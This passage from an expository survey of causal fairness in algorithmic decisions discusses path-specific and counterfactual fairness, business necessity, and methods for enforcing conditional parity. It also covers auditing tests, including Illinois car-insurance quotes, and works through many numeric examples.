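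Kilbertus and colleagues describe this as a sceptical approach, because it objects to every path from S except those that someone has cleared. They also offer a benevolent one, which accepts every path except those through features that someone has labelled as proxies. In this usage a proxy is a feature that S influences and that people think should not affect the decision, such as a name. If W is the proxy, the requirement is

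P(D | do(W = w)) = P(D | do(W = w′)) for any two values w and w′.

Suppose that living in the heavily patrolled district adds two arrests to a person's record for the same conduct. A risk score that uses arrests must then take the address as an input and subtract two arrests for residents to satisfy the equation. More generally, if W raises another input by β and that input has weight λ in the score, W must have weight −λβ. Deleting W satisfies the equation only when W influences none of the other inputs.

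β is hard to find because S may affect both where people live and how often police arrest them, so β isn't simply the difference in average arrests between the districts. Kilbertus and colleagues warn against the common shortcut of subtracting the part of a feature that W predicts, because that part mixes the influence of W with that of S. The same mixing inflated the insurer's surcharge for the city centre.

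Unresolved discrimination is harder to remove from a feature that also carries an accepted influence. In Kilbertus and colleagues' linear case, the decision rule has to take S as an input to subtract the unaccepted part. A blind rule can only remove that part by dropping the whole feature, which loses the accepted part too.

### Fair and unfair paths

Labeling variables is not enough when a single feature lies on both acceptable and unacceptable paths. Nabi and Shpitser imagine a construction firm that considers an applicant's sex, number of children and result on a strength test. They regard it as unfair for sex to affect hiring directly or through number of children, since women's careers should not suffer because they bear children. They accept an effect through strength, which the work requires. For an accounting job, the same path would be unfair.

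A path-specific effect measures the influence along chosen paths. One changes S along those paths and leaves it at its old value along the rest. Let S be 1 for women, let W be months out of work to care for children, and let L be the strength score, which time out of work may lower. The unfair effect is then

E[D(1, W(1), L(0, W(1)))] − E[D(0)].

The inner term L(0, W(1)) is the strength score of a man who took as much time out as a woman would have.

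Suppose a firm's past ratings of applicants follow these invented equations, apart from individual variation in W and L:

W = 2 + 10 × S

L = 60 − 8 × S − 0.5 × W

rating = 10 − 3 × S − 0.2 × W + L.

Women lose 3 points directly, 2 through time out of work itself (10 × 0.2), and 5 because time out lowers their strength scores (10 × 0.5), so the unfair effect is −10 points. They lose another 8 points through strength alone, which the firm may count.

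Researchers disagree about how to use such a calculation. Nabi and Shpitser refit the model so that it stays as close as possible to the data while keeping the estimated unfair effect within a chosen range. When they estimate the effect with the formula above, the new model predicts from S and background features such as age, and averages over W and L. Two women of the same age therefore get the same rating even if one is much stronger. Nabi and Shpitser consider some loss of this kind unavoidable, because each woman's recorded W and L come from the unfair world that the method is meant to correct.

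Chiappa and Gillam (2018), in *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*, reply that one can correct the individual record instead. Take a woman with 12 months out of work and a strength score of 50. Her rating would be 10 − 3 − 2.4 + 50 = 54.6. The correction removes the 10 months attributed to her sex, which leaves 2, and adds back the 5 points of strength she lost because of those months. Her rating becomes 10 − 0.4 + 55 = 64.6. A woman with the same history and a strength score of 40 would have a corrected rating of 54.6, so the correction preserves the difference in strength between them. For nonlinear models, Chiappa and Gillam use neural networks to estimate the individual variation.

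The corrected rating is better for individuals, but it credits this woman with 5 points of strength that she doesn't have. A firm could object that the work depends on her actual strength, regardless of why she lost some of it. If the firm counted the path from time out through strength as fair, the unfair effect would be −5 instead of −10. Choosing between these figures requires a judgment about fairness that can't be derived from the equations, as in the dispute over life's bias in the earlier section on relevant features.

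If every path is unfair, the result is counterfactual fairness, which Kusner and colleagues introduced in *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017). It requires that a person would have received the same decision if S, and everything S influences, had been different. In the construction example, all 18 points would have to be removed. The other approaches relax this requirement for individual paths, and auditors now use them on AI systems. *PopResume* (2026), which evaluates AI résumé screeners, measures one effect through job-relevant qualifications and another through demographic proxies. Since each kind of feature may influence the other, it calculates the effects in both possible orders and averages them.

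### How large an accepted effect may be

Labelling a path as fair permits an effect along it but doesn't limit the effect's size, so a firm might give strength three times the weight it deserves. Plečko and Bareinboim set a limit by classifying the direct, indirect and spurious parts of a gap in predictions according to whether each falls under business necessity, the legal idea that a business may use a feature it needs even if that burdens one group. Any part that does must equal the corresponding part of the gap in the true outcome Y, and the rest must be zero. If differences in strength lower women's actual job performance by 8 points on average, the firm's predictions may differ by 8 points through strength, but not by 24.

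This places two criteria that usually conflict at the ends of one scale. The result is demographic parity if nothing counts as a business necessity, and calibration if everything does. Plečko and Bareinboim see a range of standards in between and think society and the law should choose among them. However, the limit depends on an accurate Y. If Y is managers' ratings, the rule requires the firm to reproduce any prejudice in them along every path it has classed as necessary.

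A second difficulty is that turning predictions into decisions can widen the gap between groups. If everyone in one group has a 49% chance of repaying and everyone in another has a 51% chance, a bank that approves applicants above 50% turns a 2-point gap in repayment chances into a 100-point gap in approval rates. *Mind the Gap* (2024) therefore distinguishes weak from strong business necessity. Both allow the gap in the underlying prediction, but only strong business necessity also allows the extra gap created by the cut-off.

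These calculations rely on a template that Plečko and Bareinboim call the standard fairness model. It sorts all features into common causes, which S does not influence, and features between S and the outcome, which S may influence. It also assumes that no hidden variable connects the groups. They give zip code as an example of a feature that S does not influence. But where landlords or lenders once kept a racial group out of some neighbourhoods, race did influence where people lived, and a gap that the template classifies as spurious is really an indirect effect.

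Finer distinctions need further assumptions. *Causally Fair Generation with Large Language Models* (2026), which applies these ideas to text and data produced by language models, notes that ordinary data do not always determine the effect along an exempted path. In such cases, it assumes that people would keep their rank if their sex were different. For example, a woman who does better on a test than 70% of comparable women would have done better than 70% of comparable men had she been a man. This is plausible for many tests, but nobody can check it, because we can observe each person's result only for their actual sex.

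### Two histories behind the same figures

More detailed data can settle some causal disputes. Plečko and Bareinboim describe a second version of the Berkeley admissions example in which department has no effect on admission and men get a bonus of 14 points. The overall gap between men and women is the same as in their first version, but admission figures for each department would show which version was true.

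Indirect effects are harder to tell from proxy effects when S may either cause a feature or only be correlated with it. Suppose 1,000 members of a religious minority and 1,000 other residents of a city apply to a bank, and 820 of the members and 180 of the others live in the centre. Regardless of religion, the bank approves 60% of applicants from the centre and 90% of those from elsewhere. It therefore approves 65.4% of members and 84.6% of the others, a gap of 19.2 percentage points.

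In one possible history, landlords outside the centre turned members away. Religion then influences address, and address influences the decision. In another, half of the residents descend from migrants who settled in the centre. Of these descendants, 90% keep the religion and 90% live in the centre, and neither choice affects the other. Among everyone else, both figures are 10%. This second history gives exactly the same totals:

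| | Members in the centre | Members elsewhere | Others in the centre | Others elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Descendants of migrants | 810 | 90 | 90 | 10 |
| Everyone else | 10 | 90 | 90 | 810 |
| Total | 820 | 180 | 180 | 820 |

If the bank's records contain only religion, address and decision, no statistic, including conditional parity, can distinguish the two histories. Yet in the first, the 19.2 points are an indirect effect of religion, and the bank shows unresolved discrimination unless address is resolving. In the second, they are entirely spurious. Leaving the religion would not make someone more likely to get a loan, and Kilbertus and colleagues' criterion is not violated. Plečko and Bareinboim's criterion would still depend on whether the spurious part has a business justification, which seems wise, since members get fewer loans either way. A record of people's ancestry would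 help to show which history is true, because in the second, members and non-members of the same descent are equally likely to live in the centre.

Recording every variable does not always reveal whether a predictor has unresolved discrimination. Kilbertus and colleagues construct two graphs that produce identical data on S, Y, two features and the best possible prediction of Y. In the first, S influences the feature L, L influences Y, and the prediction uses L. In the second, S influences Y directly, Y influences the other feature, and the prediction combines that feature with S. L equals the same combination, so the predictions match in every case. If L is resolving, the first predictor has no unresolved discrimination, but the second does. Such exact matches are unlikely to arise by accident, but Kilbertus and colleagues point out that people who design predictors routinely create them.

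When the data do not determine an effect, Nabi and Shpitser suggest measuring the hidden variable or finding a larger set of paths whose combined effect the data do determine. That combined effect is a safe upper limit on the original one only if all the paths work in the same direction. They reject an earlier proposal to delete arrows from the causal graph until the effect becomes computable, calling it "redefining success". *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025) instead derives a range for effects that the data cannot determine exactly. If the range includes zero, the data neither prove nor rule out the accusation against the bank.

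*The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding* (2019) computes how much a hidden cause of a given strength could, at worst, reduce counterfactual fairness. In its experiments, predictors designed for counterfactual fairness lost less of their fairness than ordinary or blind predictors did, even when the hidden influence was strong. *FairPFN* (2025) removes the need for users to supply a graph by training a neural network on many artificial causal systems. This is convenient, but it moves the assumptions into the choice of artificial systems, where users can't easily inspect them. Its developers also leave business necessity to future versions.

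### Can race or sex change while all else stays fixed?

All these definitions assume that S could have been different while certain other things stayed the same. Many statisticians doubt that this makes sense. *Identifying Causes of Test Unfairness* (2026) summarises one long-standing view, that only things someone could in principle manipulate have well-defined effects, and nobody can assign a person a race.

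Greiner and Rubin answered in 2011 that a study of discrimination can examine the decision-maker's perception instead. An employer could receive an application that appears to come from either a Black or a white applicant, and the effect is the difference in the employer's response. Bertrand and Mullainathan had already measured such an effect in an experiment published in 2004. They sent employers résumés with randomly assigned names, and those with white-sounding names received 50% more calls for interviews than those with Black-sounding names.

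Treating perception of race or sex as the cause works well for a single decision by a person, but it covers less than the graphs do. Perception by admissions staff can't explain why women applied to different departments. A blind scoring formula doesn't perceive race, yet it can pass on the effects of segregation. VanderWeele and Robinson proposed in 2014 that researchers instead ask how changing a modifiable factor, such as education, would affect a racial gap. The answer can guide policy, but it doesn't show whether a particular employer discriminated.

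Issa Kohler-Hausmann and Lily Hu raise a deeper objection, which Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025) set out in *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*. Race can be a cause in a causal model only if one can change it separately from the other variables. But race is a social category, and on this view names, neighbourhoods, schools and the way people respond to them are part of what it is to be Black or white in America, rather than effects of race. Changing someone's race while keeping the name Jamal and a degree from Howard University, a historically Black university, would then be like changing an object from red to blue while keeping it crimson. If so, the graph's arrow from race to neighbourhood is a mistake, and so is the idea of a direct effect that remains when neighbourhood stays fixed.

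Sen and Wasow offer a partial solution by describing race as a "bundle of sticks". Researchers can vary one stick, such as a name or a neighbourhood, and study its effect. Critics reply that the effect of one stick isn't the effect of race. Mossé and colleagues want to keep race itself as a cause. They reject the assumption that every variable has to appear in one model at one level of detail. If a bird that pecks at anything red pecks at a crimson object, it does so because the object is crimson and also because it is red. Likewise, one model can describe race and another can describe the features that make it up, with a rule that links them. Nobody can then change race without changing some of those features, but this is no more of a problem than being unable to change an object's colour without changing its shade.

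The analogy is limited because all shades of red have the same effect on the bird, whereas changing only a name may affect an employer differently from changing a name, a school and a neighbourhood together. Mossé and colleagues accept that someone has to judge which changes count as a change of race. Their framework makes that judgement explicit so that others can challenge it.

Leavitt (2026) argues in *Which Effect of Race?* that both camps needlessly assume a causal effect must hold all else equal. If a prosecutor had instead read a file that differed in race and in other respects, the difference in the prosecutor's response would still be a causal effect. Suppose a prosecutor charges 50% of people arrested in Brownsville, a poor and largely Black part of Brooklyn, and 30% of those arrested on Manhattan's wealthy Upper East Side, whatever their race. With neighbourhood fixed, the effect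 of race is zero. But if 80% of the files on Black people and 20% of those on white people come from Brownsville, with the rest from the Upper East Side, the effect is 12 percentage points when neighbourhood varies with race.

Leavitt shows that the choice matters in practice by reanalysing a Spanish-language campaign experiment. Hispanic voters showed no detectable preference for a Hispanic candidate when all other traits were equal, but they did prefer the Hispanic candidate when other traits varied as they do between the groups. But researchers may not be able to choose when an experiment relies on perceived race, because a name that changes the reader's impression of race may also change the impression of class. The experiment then measures the combined effect of both.

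*Counterfactual Situation Testing* (2025) takes a similar approach to individual complaints. Suppose a woman earns $40,000 and a causal model estimates that she would have earned $45,000 as a man. An ordinary test compares a bank's treatment of her with its treatment of men who earn $40,000. Counterfactual situation testing compares her with men who earn $45,000, on the view that her lower salary is part of being a woman in that labour market. The result depends on the accuracy of the $45,000 estimate.

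Kohler-Hausmann and Hu could accept much of this, since they have long held that one can't measure discrimination without deciding what race is and what is wrong with acting on it. Leavitt agrees that the choice of effect is partly a claim about what a racial category is, but denies that this rules out causal methods. Some effects fall between Leavitt's two extremes because they hold some traits fixed and let others vary with race. Conditional parity does this, with the fixed traits in L and the others in W.

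## Making a model satisfy the criterion, and what it costs

The bank in the loan example fails conditional parity given income because it favours the north of the city, where most of group A lives. It might have a good reason. Suppose 95% of high earners in the north would repay a loan, compared with 80% in the south, and these rates are the same for both groups. To satisfy the criterion, the bank has to ignore where applicants live or use that information differently for the two groups.

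### Dropping postcode or adjusting by group

There are 600 high earners in group A and 300 in group B. If the bank had money for 540 loans to them and cared only about repayment, it would lend to the 540 northerners, who make up 80% of the high earners in group A and 20% of those in group B. Conditional parity requires it to lend to 60% of the high earners in each group.

A blind rule can't approve equal shares of both groups and still use postcode. If the bank approves a share n of northerners and a share s of southerners, it approves 0.8n + 0.2s of group A and 0.2n + 0.8s of group B. The two shares are equal only when n = s. The bank can therefore draw lots among all high earners, or look at group membership and lend to the 60% of each group most likely to repay.

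| | Group A, north | Group A, south | Group B, north | Group B, south | Expected defaults |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repayment only | 480 of 480 | 0 of 120 | 60 of 60 | 0 of 240 | 27 |
| Postcode dropped | 288 of 480 | 72 of 120 | 36 of 60 | 144 of 240 | 59 |
| Postcode kept, adjusted by group | 360 of 480 | 0 of 120 | 60 of 60 | 120 of 240 | 45 |

Dropping postcode more than doubles the defaults. Adjusting by group avoids 14 of them but treats people with the same income and postcode differently. A northerner in group B is certain to get a loan, while a northerner in group A has a 75% chance.

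Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, proved that when the number of people accepted from each group is fixed, using S openly is always at least as accurate as not using it. The most accurate rule accepts the people most likely to succeed in each group, and any other rule with the same numbers must pass over someone for a less likely candidate. The proof concerns demographic parity, but the argument also works within each income band.

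As a compromise, many designers have tried to use S in training but not in the finished model. Lipton and colleagues call such methods disparate learning processes and think they combine the drawbacks of both options. If the other features reveal S completely, a flexible enough model can infer S and make the same decisions as a rule that uses S openly. If they reveal it only partly, the model favours people whose other features resemble those of the disadvantaged group.

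They illustrate this with 2,000 invented job candidates. Women average 5 years of experience and men 11, and the employer has always hired on experience alone. A blind model trained for equal hiring rates nearly equalizes them by giving weight to hair length. It rejects some short-haired women whom the old rule would have hired, and it hires some long-haired men whom the old rule would have rejected. Lipton and colleagues add that such methods reward designers for collecting more features that predict S, even if those features don't help predict the outcome. *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) uses this example to warn that reducing a measured gap without asking what caused it can make the injustice worse.

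### Correcting past decisions

The oldest way to enforce conditional parity changes the training data. Kamiran, Žliobaitė and Calders called it local massaging, and it has four steps:

1. Divide the past cases by their value of L.
2. At each value, choose the approval rate that both groups should have had.
3. Rank the people in each group by how strong their applications were. Change the weakest approvals in the favoured group to rejections, and the strongest rejections in the other group to approvals, until both groups have the chosen rate.
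4. Train an ordinary model on the corrected data.

The method changes the decisions in borderline cases because a small bonus or penalty for group membership would have decided them. A variant keeps the decisions as they are and duplicates or removes borderline cases instead.

In the original loan example, the bank approved 516 of group A's 600 high earners and 222 of group B's 300. If the chosen rate is 80%, the average of the two groups' rates, the method withdraws 36 approvals from group A and adds 18 in group B. Corbett-Davies and colleagues describe a version that keeps the total number of positive decisions unchanged at each value of L. The common rate is then 82%, and 24 approvals move from group A to group B.

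Correcting the data doesn't guarantee that the new model satisfies the criterion. If the bank ranks its applicants by postcode, group A's weakest approvals are all in the south, and removing 36 of them leaves 48 of its 120 southerners approved. In group B, the 18 new approvals go to the 6 rejected northerners and 12 southerners. In the corrected data, 91% of northerners and 63% of southerners are approved. A blind model that learns these two rates will approve 86% of group A and 69% of group B. The gap grows from 12 points to 17, although the corrected data had no gap. To benefit from the correction, the bank would have to let the model use S or stop it from using postcode.

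Xu and colleagues object that the method can greatly reduce accuracy and offers no way to accept a little unfairness in exchange for better predictions. It also needs enough people from both groups at every value of L, which is unlikely if L combines several features.

### Adding a penalty during training

Xu and colleagues train a single model on everyone and penalise it for unfairness. Training minimises

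prediction error + λ × unfairness,

where the designer chooses λ. At λ = 0 the model ignores fairness, and a larger λ makes it give up more accuracy for a smaller gap. If L has few values, their measure ΔCF, the average absolute gap, can serve as the unfairness term. It does not work when L is continuous or has very many values, because there are then too few people at each value to estimate a gap.

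Their solution uses three neural networks. The first turns a person's features, including S, into a list of numbers Z. The second predicts Y from Z. The third, called the adversary, predicts S from Z and L. If Z is independent of S given L, Z does not improve the adversary's prediction beyond what L already provides, and any decision based on Z alone satisfies conditional parity.

The adversary's output h is a number between 0 and 1, with 1 meaning that it is sure the person has S = 1. Its score is

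Q(h) = E[1(S = 1) × P(S = 0 | L) × h(Z, L)] − E[1(S = 0) × P(S = 1 | L) × h(Z, L)],

where 1(…) equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The adversary gains from a high h for people with S = 1 and loses from a high h for the others. The probabilities are weights that give both groups the same total weight at each value of L, however unequal their numbers. An adversary that used only L would therefore score zero. The penalty is the highest score any adversary could achieve, and it is zero exactly when Z is independent of S given L.

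Each round of training adjusts the first two networks once to reduce the total of error and penalty, then adjusts the adversary several times to raise its score. The last stage freezes Z and trains the second network further for accuracy.

Xu and colleagues tested their method on three datasets. They predicted high income in the Adult census data, holding occupation fixed (14 values); prestigious jobs in a Dutch census, holding education fixed (7 values); and reoffending in the COMPAS data, holding the degree of the charge fixed (2 values). They compared it with an earlier adversarial method, which they had adapted to conditional parity. On the COMPAS data, their method was more accurate at the same level of fairness. On the two censuses, the methods had similar trade-offs, but theirs could reach smaller gaps, especially on the Adult data, where the fixed feature had the most values.

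### Small penalties and large gaps

Ghassemi, Mishler and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing and Enforcing Conditional Fairness via Optimal Transport*, showed that this penalty can be small when the gap is large. They rewrote it as

penalty = E[max(0, P(S = 1 | Z, L) − P(S = 1 | L))],

which measures how much Z reveals about S, whereas conditional parity concerns how much the decision differs between groups. If Z is simply a yes-or-no decision, a little algebra shows that the penalty at each value of L is the gap in approval rates multiplied by p(1 − p), where p is one group's share of the people there. With a gap of 24 points, the penalty is 0.06 if the groups are equally large and about 0.002 if one of them makes up 1%.

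A designer can compensate with a larger λ if p is similar across values of L. If p varies, no single λ is right, and training will concentrate on values of L where the groups are balanced and neglect those where one group is rare. The problem is worse when the model decides an amount, such as the size of a loan, because the second network may multiply a tiny difference in Z between the groups by any factor, which can produce a large difference in money.

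Wei and Niethammer (2021), in *The Fairness-Accuracy Pareto Front*, identify another weakness of any method that adds a weighted penalty to the error. Suppose three models have (error, unfairness) values of (0, 10), (6, 6) and (10, 0). The middle one is a reasonable compromise, but no penalty weight λ selects it. At λ = 1 its total is 12 and the others' is 10, and at any other λ one of the extremes beats it by more. Wei and Niethammer propose minimising the larger of the two weighted quantities instead of their sum. With equal weights, the middle model scores 6 and the others 10, so the middle model is selected.

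### Matching whole distributions

Ghassemi and colleagues directly penalise the difference between the groups' outputs, measured by the Wasserstein distance from optimal transport theory. If each group's outputs are pictured as a pile of sand along a line, the distance is the least work needed to reshape one pile into the other, where work is the amount of sand moved multiplied by how far it travels. For example, among applicants with the same income, a bank might offer $50,000 loans to everyone in group A, $100,000 loans to half of group B and nothing to the other half. The average loans are equal, but the distance is $50,000 because all the sand has to move that far.

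One of their methods, FairLeap, calculates this distance at each value of L and adds a weighted average of the distances to the prediction error. Suppose there are ten times as many women as men, and the bank treats the sexes differently only at low incomes. If most women have high incomes and most men have low incomes, weighting by the number of people would make the disparity look small, although it affects most of the men. FairLeap can instead give every value of L the same weight, or weight each value by the average of the share of women and the share of men who have it.

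The other method, FairBiT, compares the groups in a single calculation. It describes each person by their L and the model's output, and looks for the smallest total change that would turn one group's distribution into the other's. A change in L counts as very large, so the calculation matches people with equal L wherever it can. Neither method needs S when making a decision, which Ghassemi and colleagues present as an advantage over Xu and colleagues' method. But this also makes both methods disparate learning processes of the kind that Lipton and colleagues criticised.

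The table shows results for two of the four datasets used in the experiments, with each method at the setting that gave the smallest disparity. S is sex in both datasets. The task in the drug data was to predict whether each of 1,885 people had ever used cannabis, with education as L. The task in the Adult data was to predict income, with occupation as L. Accuracy here is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen person who has the outcome above one who doesn't, so guessing scores 0.5.

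| | Drug data: accuracy | Drug data: disparity | Adult: accuracy | Adult: disparity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.85 | 0.082 | 0.83 | 0.080 |
| Xu and colleagues' method | 0.80 | 0.051 | 0.76 | 0.056 |
| FairBiT | 0.81 | 0.002 | 0.80 | 0.035 |
| Only L as input | 0.60 | 0.001 | 0.55 | about 0 |

On the drug data, FairBiT removed nearly all of the disparity and lost far less accuracy than a model that used only education. The Adult results are less certain because the disparities varied widely across ten runs.

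These methods help less on the other two datasets. When predicting law students' first-year grades with admission-test scores as L, the average squared error was 0.76 without correction, 0.80 with FairBiT at its strongest setting, and 0.81 with test scores alone. When predicting crime rates in 1,994 communities with median income as L, the error was 0.05 with FairBiT at its strongest setting and 0.04 with income alone. A milder FairBiT setting had an error of 0.03 but left some disparity. A designer should therefore try the simplest option, using only L, first.

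The disparity measure in the table can give a worse score to a model that satisfies conditional parity than to one that doesn't. In the law-school results, a model that uses only L scored 0.003, even though it satisfies conditional parity exactly. FairBiT scored 0.001 but still treated men and women with similar test scores differently. This can happen because L is distributed differently across the groups, so the calculation has to match some people whose L differs. Differences between their outputs then count as disparity even when L justifies them. FairBiT also took about two hours to train on the law-school data, while the other methods took less than ten minutes.

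### An exact formula for linear models

More recent work has made the trade-off easier to control in simple models. Tierny and colleagues derived a formula in 2025 that corrects a linear model's predictions without any retraining:

corrected prediction = m + r × (prediction − group's average) / group's standard deviation.

The standard deviation measures how spread out the group's predictions are. The value m is the average of the groups' means, and r is the average of their standard deviations, both weighted by group size. Suppose two groups of equal size have mean predictions of 60 and 50 and standard deviations of 10 and 20, so m is 55 and r is 15. After correction, a prediction of 60 becomes 55 in the first group and 62.5 in the second.

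A designer who wants only a partial correction can mix the original and corrected predictions. The best mixture for keeping a share ε of the original unfairness gives the original prediction a weight of √ε and the corrected one a weight of 1 − √ε. For example, keeping a quarter of the unfairness means weighting the two equally. Unlike λ, ε specifies in advance how much unfairness will remain.

The formula assumes that the features have bell-shaped distributions, and it requires the value of S for every decision. It also enforces demographic parity. Applying it separately at each value of L would give conditional parity, but this would again require enough people from both groups at every value.

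### The cost in Broward County

Corbett-Davies and colleagues made an early estimate of the cost of fairness criteria outside the laboratory, using data on defendants in Broward County, Florida. If detaining one person costs as much as a fraction c of a violent crime, the net benefit of a detention rule is

E[D × (risk − c)],

where risk is the defendant's chance of committing a violent crime if released. Without a fairness criterion, the best rule detains everyone whose risk is above c. The criteria in the table lead to race-specific cut-offs instead, so the best rule detains some people below c and releases others above it.

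| Criterion | Share of detainees who are low risk | Estimated increase in violent crime |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | 17% | 9% |
| Predictive equality | 14% | 7% |
| Conditional parity | 10% | 4% |

"Low risk" here means that the best rule without a fairness criterion would have released the person. Of the three criteria, conditional parity worsened outcomes the least because it allows differences that follow from the legitimate factors.

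All the figures are positive, as expected, since adding a requirement can't improve on the best rule available without it. Their sizes are informative but depend on one county's data and on an accurate record of violent crime. The calculation also leaves out long-term effects, such as what detention does to someone's job or family.

A court does not have to choose between these criteria as they stand. Plečko and Bareinboim used Broward County data to construct predictions for a court that accepts the spurious part of the racial gap but not the direct and indirect effects of race. These predictions were closer to demographic parity than those of COMPAS, but did not fully satisfy it.

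### Worse on every stated goal

Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022) argue in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* that causal fairness criteria often bring no benefit to disadvantaged groups. Such a benefit might justify some increase in crime or defaults, but they prove that a policy satisfying one of these criteria is almost always worse than some other policy on every goal the decision-makers have.

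Their example is a college with a limited number of places. The decision-makers want more graduates and more students from an underrepresented racial group, and they disagree only about how much diversity matters. The theorem relies on these assumptions:

- The decision-makers agree on whether admitting a given applicant is worthwhile at all, and on how to rank applicants of the same race.
- The value of admitting different applicants varies smoothly, without large numbers of people tied at the same value.
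- The population is not one of a set of exceptional cases so rare that one would never expect to meet them by chance.

Under these assumptions, an efficient policy sets one cut-off for each racial group and admits everyone above it. With two groups and a fixed number of places, choosing one cut-off determines the other. Counterfactual equalized odds requires equal admission rates across races among applicants who would graduate if admitted, and also among those who would not. The first requirement is enough to determine both cut-offs, so it would be a coincidence if an efficient policy also met the second.

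The proof also covers path-specific and counterfactual fairness. Conditional parity is not part of the theorem, but the same counting argument applies if L has several values, since each value adds a requirement and the college still has only two cut-offs. Demographic parity adds just one requirement, so an efficient policy can satisfy it.

Nilforoshan and colleagues simulated 100,000 college applicants. In the simulation, race affects educational opportunities, which affect both preparation for college and test scores, and the college sees only race and scores. For every causal criterion they tried, another policy produced more graduates and a more diverse class than the policy that satisfied the criterion. Counterfactual fairness did worst, because it required the college to choose all its students by lottery.

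To see why, take the applicant with the highest chance of admission, and suppose she belongs to group A. Counterfactual fairness requires her chance to equal the average chance of the people she might have been in group B. That average can equal the maximum only if all of them have the maximum chance. If she might have had any test score, then everyone in group B must have the maximum chance, and by the same reasoning so must everyone in group A. The result depends on uncertainty about what her score would have been. If race lowered everyone's score by exactly 10 points, the college could satisfy the criterion with cut-offs 10 points apart. The result also doesn't apply to versions such as Nabi and Shpitser's, which don't require equality for every combination of recorded features, although policies that satisfy those versions are usually still inefficient.

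A defender of causal fairness can reject the list of goals. People who object to being judged by their race care about how a college chooses as well as whom it chooses, and producing more graduates does not address that complaint. The theorem also does not measure how much worse a fair policy is, and it covers only exact fairness, so a policy that is fair within a small tolerance might be efficient. Finally, the better policies use a separate cut-off for each race, which US universities can no longer do openly since the Supreme Court's 2023 ruling, so knowing that these policies exist is of little use to them.

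Nilforoshan and colleagues recommend including diversity among the goals and choosing the policy with the best expected results, instead of restricting how the policy may work. They concede that this is hard in practice, because it requires estimating the effects of each decision and finding out how much people value diversity compared with graduation.

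## Testing real systems

The bank in the loan example had 2,000 applicants and two income bands, so checking its decisions took only a few divisions. A real lender may have ten relevant features. If each has three levels, there are 59,049 combinations, and even 100,000 applicants would average fewer than two per combination. Auditors therefore face the same shortage of data as the methods for enforcing the criterion. Even with 50 people from each group at one value of L and an approval rate of about half, chance alone typically moves the gap between the groups' approval rates by 10 percentage points.

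The usual remedy is to merge values into bands, but this can show a gap where none exists. Suppose a bank decides on income alone, and each extra $1,000 raises the chance of approval by one percentage point. In the band from $40,000 to $60,000, group A averages $52,000 and group B averages $48,000. Group A's approval rate in that band will be 4 percentage points higher, even though people with the same income have the same chance of approval.

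### What no test can do

Using exact incomes instead of bands makes L continuous. Shah and Peters (2018), in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, proved a limit on tests in this case. If a test keeps its rate of false alarms below some level, such as 5%, in every population where conditional independence holds, then it detects any violation at most 5% of the time, which is no better than ignoring the data and reporting violations at random at that rate. This is true however severe the violation and however large the sample.

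The proof relies on hiding information in distant decimal places. Suppose a bank discriminates openly at every income level. Now suppose everyone's income changes by a tiny fraction of a cent, so that the last digits encode the person's group. In this second population, income fully determines S, so S adds nothing once income is known, and conditional parity holds. But samples from the two populations look almost identical, so any test will flag both banks at nearly the same rate. A test that flags the second bank at most 5% of the time therefore can't reliably catch the first.

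Demographic parity is easier to test. The auditor can shuffle the group labels many times and count how often a gap as large as the real one appears. This doesn't work for conditional parity, because shuffling the labels also destroys any legitimate link between S and L.

Nobody's income really encodes their race in its distant decimals, but ruling that out is an assumption, and the theorem shows that every useful test needs one. Shah and Peters describe three ways around it:

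- If L has only a few values, the auditor can run an ordinary test at each value and combine the results.
- If the auditor knows how S depends on L, a valid test exists. This is the case in an experiment where the auditor assigns S at random.
- If the auditor can predict both D and S from L accurately enough, the prediction errors provide a test.

For the last of these, the auditor multiplies each person's two errors:

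R = (D − D predicted from L) × (S − S predicted from L).

If people in group S = 1 get more approvals than is usual for their L, R tends to be positive. The test statistic is √n times the average of R, divided by the standard deviation of R, where n is the number of people. Under conditional parity, it falls outside −1.96 to 1.96 about 5% of the time. This requires the product of the two models' mean squared errors to shrink faster than 1/n, a fairly mild condition. But the test can miss gaps that cancel out, such as those at the college described earlier, where the average of R is zero.

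### Quotes from 34 insurers

Huang and Hooker (2026), in *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, tested car-insurance prices for conditional parity. They used quotes that ProPublica published in 2017 for 34 Illinois insurers in 923 zip codes. Every quote was for the same imaginary driver, with only her zip code changed. She was a 30-year-old teacher with excellent credit, no accidents and a 2016 Toyota Camry.

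S is 1 for the 104 zip codes where at least half of the residents are not white. L consists of the logarithm of the state's figure for insurance losses per vehicle and an indicator for Chicago. The average quote was $482 in the minority zip codes and $356 elsewhere, a difference of 35%, while the state's loss figure was only 12% higher. To see how much of the difference remains with L held fixed, Huang and Hooker fitted this equation separately for each insurer:

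log price = constant + β × S + γ × log losses + ψ × Chicago + remainder.

The ratio of prices between comparable minority and white zip codes is e^β. Testing this ratio is weaker than testing the full criterion because it compares averages and assumes the same percentage gap at every value of L.

The usual formula for the uncertainty in β assumes that the remainder is random noise. But a pricing algorithm always gives the same driver at the same address the same quote, so the remainder is the difference between the insurer's real formula and the simple equation. This difference may be larger in some kinds of zip code than in others.

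A comparison of two averages, with nothing held fixed, shows why this matters. Let v₁ and v₀ be the variances of price in the minority and white zip codes, and n₁ and n₀ the numbers of zip codes. The correct and usual formulas for the squared standard error of the gap are

correct: v₁/n₁ + v₀/n₀,

usual: v₁/n₀ + v₀/n₁.

The usual formula for the standard error in effect divides each group's variance by the size of the other group. If prices have a standard deviation of $60 among the 104 minority zip codes and $20 among the other 819, the correct standard error is $5.92, but the usual formula gives $2.87. If the two standard deviations are swapped, the correct standard error is $2.87 and the usual formula gives $5.92.

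Huang and Hooker's correction, a sandwich estimator, uses the size of the remainder at each zip code. Halbert White published the basic version in 1980 for a different purpose. For the Illinois insurers, the corrected standard errors of β were between 0.685 and 1.775 times the usual ones, and 14 of the 34 differed by more than 15%. Because the correction can raise or lower the standard error, an auditor can't replace it with a safety margin in one direction. The correction also treats zip codes as independent. Insurers often price neighbouring ones alike, so the true uncertainty may be larger.

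### Making the firm prove its case

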